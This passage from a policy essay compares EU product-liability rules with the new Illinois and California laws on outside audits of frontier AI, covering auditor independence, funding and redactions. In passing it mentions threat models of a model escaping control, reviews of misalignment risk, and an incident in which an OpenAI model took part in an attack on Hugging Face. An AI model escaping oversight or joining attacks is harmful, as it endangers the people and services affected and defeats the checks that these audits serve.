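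EU law on medical devices has since changed, and a 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act is closer to the older rules. Where a notified body certifies an AI provider's quality system, it must carry out periodic audits and "may" run additional tests of the AI system, but the Act doesn't require surprise visits. The Act does require the notified body to run its own tests before certification if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. That would help more against careless testing than against a company that changed its system after approval and kept the old paperwork.

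### What a certificate is worth after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

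A certificate does not protect a manufacturer from a claim. If an AI system that sets the dose for an insulin pump meets every relevant standard but gives a patient an overdose, the court has to decide whether the pump was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and compliance with safety rules is only part of the evidence. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, but standards are voluntary, so following one probably isn't enough. The manufacturer may have a better defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

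Failing to comply has a stronger effect than complying. If the patient shows that the pump breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, which is help that subpostmasters did not have when they asked for Horizon's error records.

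The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. The 10 suitable applicants whom the hiring system rejected would therefore need to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, even if the system breached the AI Act. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

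Certifiers are also not among the businesses that an injured person can sue under the directive. Someone harmed by a certified product whose maker has gone bankrupt would still have to rely on national law to sue the certifier, as the women with PIP implants did.

The AI Act's high-risk rules, including its accuracy requirement, don't bind providers of standalone systems until December 2027. Someone injured by such a system early that year can sue under the new directive, but can't use a breach of the accuracy requirement to make the court presume a defect.

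## Outside audits of frontier AI in the United States

European law presumes that a product complies if the company follows a published standard. Three American states instead require large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to publish their own safety rules. Illinois will also require an outside auditor to check each year whether a developer has followed its rules. California will designate organisations to assess AI risks, but nobody has to hire one. Several big developers have promised the White House that they will use outside auditors.

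### Three standards an auditor could apply

An audit's verdict can depend on whether the auditor judges a developer against the developer's own published framework, against a standard that the state sets, or by a method that the auditor devises.

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that answers more than 80% of a set of hard virology questions correctly. Its new model scores 70%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. Suppose the state's standard requires safeguards for any score above 60%. Another auditor ignores the questions and runs a trial to see whether the model helps novices with laboratory work.

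| Standard | What the auditor asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's framework | Did the model score above 80%? | Pass |
| The state's standard | Did the model score above 60%? | Fail |
| The auditor's own method | Do novices do much better with the model than without it? | Depends on the trial |

A pass under the framework means the developer kept its promise. The model would also have passed if the framework had set the limit at 95%. A pass under the state's standard would mean the model stayed within a limit set by officials, whom voters can blame if the limit is wrong. The reliability of a pass by the auditor's own method depends on the auditor's competence and independence, and a different auditor might have failed the same model.

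### Illinois and the developer's own framework

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the bill would also have required them to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the state's Attorney General, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That requirement was removed before the bill passed. Advocates also failed to get audits into New York's similar RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

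They succeeded in Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The audit rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law addresses catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The law would not cover a chatbot that gave one person fatal advice.

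From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to pay for a yearly "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires each developer to have a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, and to comply with it. An auditor can therefore report that the framework omits a subject or that the developer hasn't followed it. But the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no standard for how well the safeguards have to work. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards".

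Two provisions go a little further. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The same section of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could arguably ask what grounds a developer had for calling a model safe. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that was sincerely and reasonably wrong would not violate it.

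The Illinois audits mostly test whether a developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The main protection against vague frameworks is publicity, because developers must publish their frameworks and justify any important change within 30 days. That will only help if somebody reads the frameworks and can impose consequences for weak ones.

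In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would have gone further. Twice a year, licensed auditors would have assessed both a developer's compliance and the adequacy of its framework. The bill has not become law.

Even whether a company has met a standard can be a matter of judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models' risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A simple pass would also have hidden a disagreement about evidence in an earlier METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's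 Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from models pursuing their own goals was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but calls the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### California and the auditor's own methods

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. By 1 January 2028 the agency must work out what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them and when it will suspend them. The text sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

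Applicants propose the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they want to use. The agency can presumably reject an applicant whose methods are poor, but it will need to examine them closely. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, found that about 30% of it was broken. The agency must also consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But nothing in the law requires the agency to say what score or level of risk is acceptable in a model.

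Under an earlier version of the bill, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, a seven-member commission would have published a "minimum compliance standard" for meeting state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded it. The legislature then dropped the commission and both standards, so California will now set standards for auditors, who will largely decide the standards for models.

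The independence rules allow an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, depends on the assessed company for its operations or management, and can reach conclusions free of that company's control.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers people who audit whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law (final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit in California must be registered. Auditors may not check their own work or audit a company in which they have a financial interest likely to impair their independence. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and each report must list important gaps in the evidence available to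 them. Accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of these requirements.

The legislature weakened one of the independence rules. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start at the company the following week. By contrast, anyone who had significant responsibility at the company for the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

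### The White House commitments

In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

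| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies hire outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |
| 1 January 2028 | First Illinois audits; California's criteria for IVOs |
| 1 January 2029 | Registration of auditors in California |

Companies may therefore sign contracts with auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This need not do much harm, since finding a competent auditor takes time and a contract can leave room for later standards. But a company that fixes the scope of the work in December will have chosen the first standard itself. The January standards may do little to change this, because a company can have excellent internal controls (the procedures it uses to make sure its staff follow the rules) even when the rules are weak.

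Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria are due, so the first Illinois auditors may not have a California designation to show their competence. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI.

### The defence that developers lost

According to the bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers of AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person harmed proved otherwise.

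Lawyers for injured consumers had good reason to object to this presumption. A person who sues for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, and the presumption would have made that harder. The evidence for it would have come from a certifier that the developer picked and that wrote its own requirements. A certificate from a body that the manufacturer chose and paid did not protect the women who received PIP implants.

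Supporters could reply that the injured person could still rebut the presumption, and that American courts give plaintiffs much wider access to a company's documents than the subpostmasters had. They could add that developers needed a reason to seek certification because it was voluntary. I find the consumer side more convincing, because a developer would have received the benefit whether or not the certifier's tests were any good.

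Legislators had removed the presumption by January 2026, when the bill centred on a state commission. The remaining clause makes the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury that it had an audit, but the jury can still decide that the audit was worthless. The clause also covers audits that went badly, so an injured person might use one to show that the developer had been warned.

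It is unclear which audits the clause covers. The version that the Assembly committee added in July referred to standards that the commission would publish. The final version refers to standards "identified under this chapter", although the agency no longer has to write any for AI models. A court may have to decide whether an IVO's own methods count as such standards once the agency has designated the IVO.

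### What supporters and opponents said

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. The argument for independent verification is that technology changes faster than legislation. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, wrote that technical rules in a statute risk "becoming obsolete before implementation", whereas independent experts could keep standards up to date. Omidyar Network, another supporter, wrote that California would set the outcomes it wanted and qualified experts would check whether AI systems achieved them.

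Both groups were writing about the version with a commission. The final law keeps the experts but doesn't require the state to set the outcomes, so Omidyar Network's argument no longer fits it well. The experts will have to decide both what counts as safe enough and how to measure it, a difficulty Europe also has with its technical committees.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could know enough to set standards for everything from health care to transport. It also worried that the commission's standards might become rules in practice without going through the usual public rulemaking process. Dropping the commission answered both objections, but it also removed the one body that could have made different auditors apply the same test.

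That matters because a developer can choose its auditor. If a model is unsafe and each of five IVOs, working independently, has an 80% chance of noticing, the chance that all five notice is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A developer that tried all five would therefore have about a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable assessment. SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year on their methods, but not on their verdicts, and nothing in it would oblige the developer to publish any unfavourable assessments. Real auditors probably wouldn't be fully independent, since they would use some of the same tests. If the agency heard about the unfavourable assessments, it could also suspend an IVO whose conduct raised doubts about its competence.

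TechNet, a trade association, argued that separate state frameworks would leave developers with conflicting best practices, citing proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. For frontier models, the conflict looks modest so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws in California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized". SB 813 also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements, as far as practicable.

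In a letter about AB 1405, industry groups had also written that the market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. That description was fair, and it is a reason both to delay compulsory audits and to start building the profession, which is roughly what California has done. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer the federal government to require assessments.

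For now, a developer has little legal reason to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Without the presumption, the main reasons to hire an IVO are that customers or insurers might ask for an assessment and that a good one might help in court.

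### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer pays the auditor, and in California it may pay. Both states forbid fees that depend on the audit's outcome, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. That reason is stronger in a small market, and few companies both train frontier models and earn $500 million a year. An auditor with two such clients could lose half its income by losing one.

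AI companies can also pay evaluators in computing power. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. For the investigation, METR used a model from the same family as the one in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, excerpts an article reporting that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. Without that help, an evaluator would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less.

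A policy proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, summarised in the Assembly committee's analysis, included government grants or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California adopted the idea.

### Who sees the evidence

An auditor who sees everything may be able to tell the public very little. The arrangements differ:

| Arrangement | Who gets the results |
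|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The public and the state get a copy with the developer's redactions |
| California audit under AB 1405 | The audited company |
| Assessment by a California IVO | No one by law, apart from a yearly report on the IVO's methods |
| METR at Anthropic | The public, with Anthropic's redactions |

Illinois law entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read it on the premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The developer can then redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. Those redactions also apply to the Attorney General's right to see the report. But the law exempts unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected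 officials to obtain them sometimes.

METR's October review at Anthropic relied on the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. That month the company brought in six METR employees with access similar to its own staff's. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions under the new terms. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

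Anthropic used that power the following month. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern in a report on how quickly AI can improve AI. METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

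### Who answers for an approved model

None of the three state laws on safety frameworks lets an injured person sue a developer for violating it. MultiState notes that only each state's attorney general can enforce them. An injured person can still bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and in California the jury may hear about any audit. SB 813 also says that failing to meet a standard under it does not by itself make anyone liable.

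The auditor faces less legal risk. A California auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General, but AB 1405 doesn't give victims a claim for damages. They would have to rely on general law, which has favored auditors. In Bily v Arthur Young (1992), California's Supreme Court held that accountants who audit a company's books generally owe a duty of care to their client and not to the investors who read the report. That case concerned financial losses, and a court might rule differently if a dangerous model had injured people.

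California's SB 813 requires the agency to post a notice on its website that the state doesn't endorse any AI system. AB 1405 requires a similar notice that the state doesn't endorse any registered auditor.
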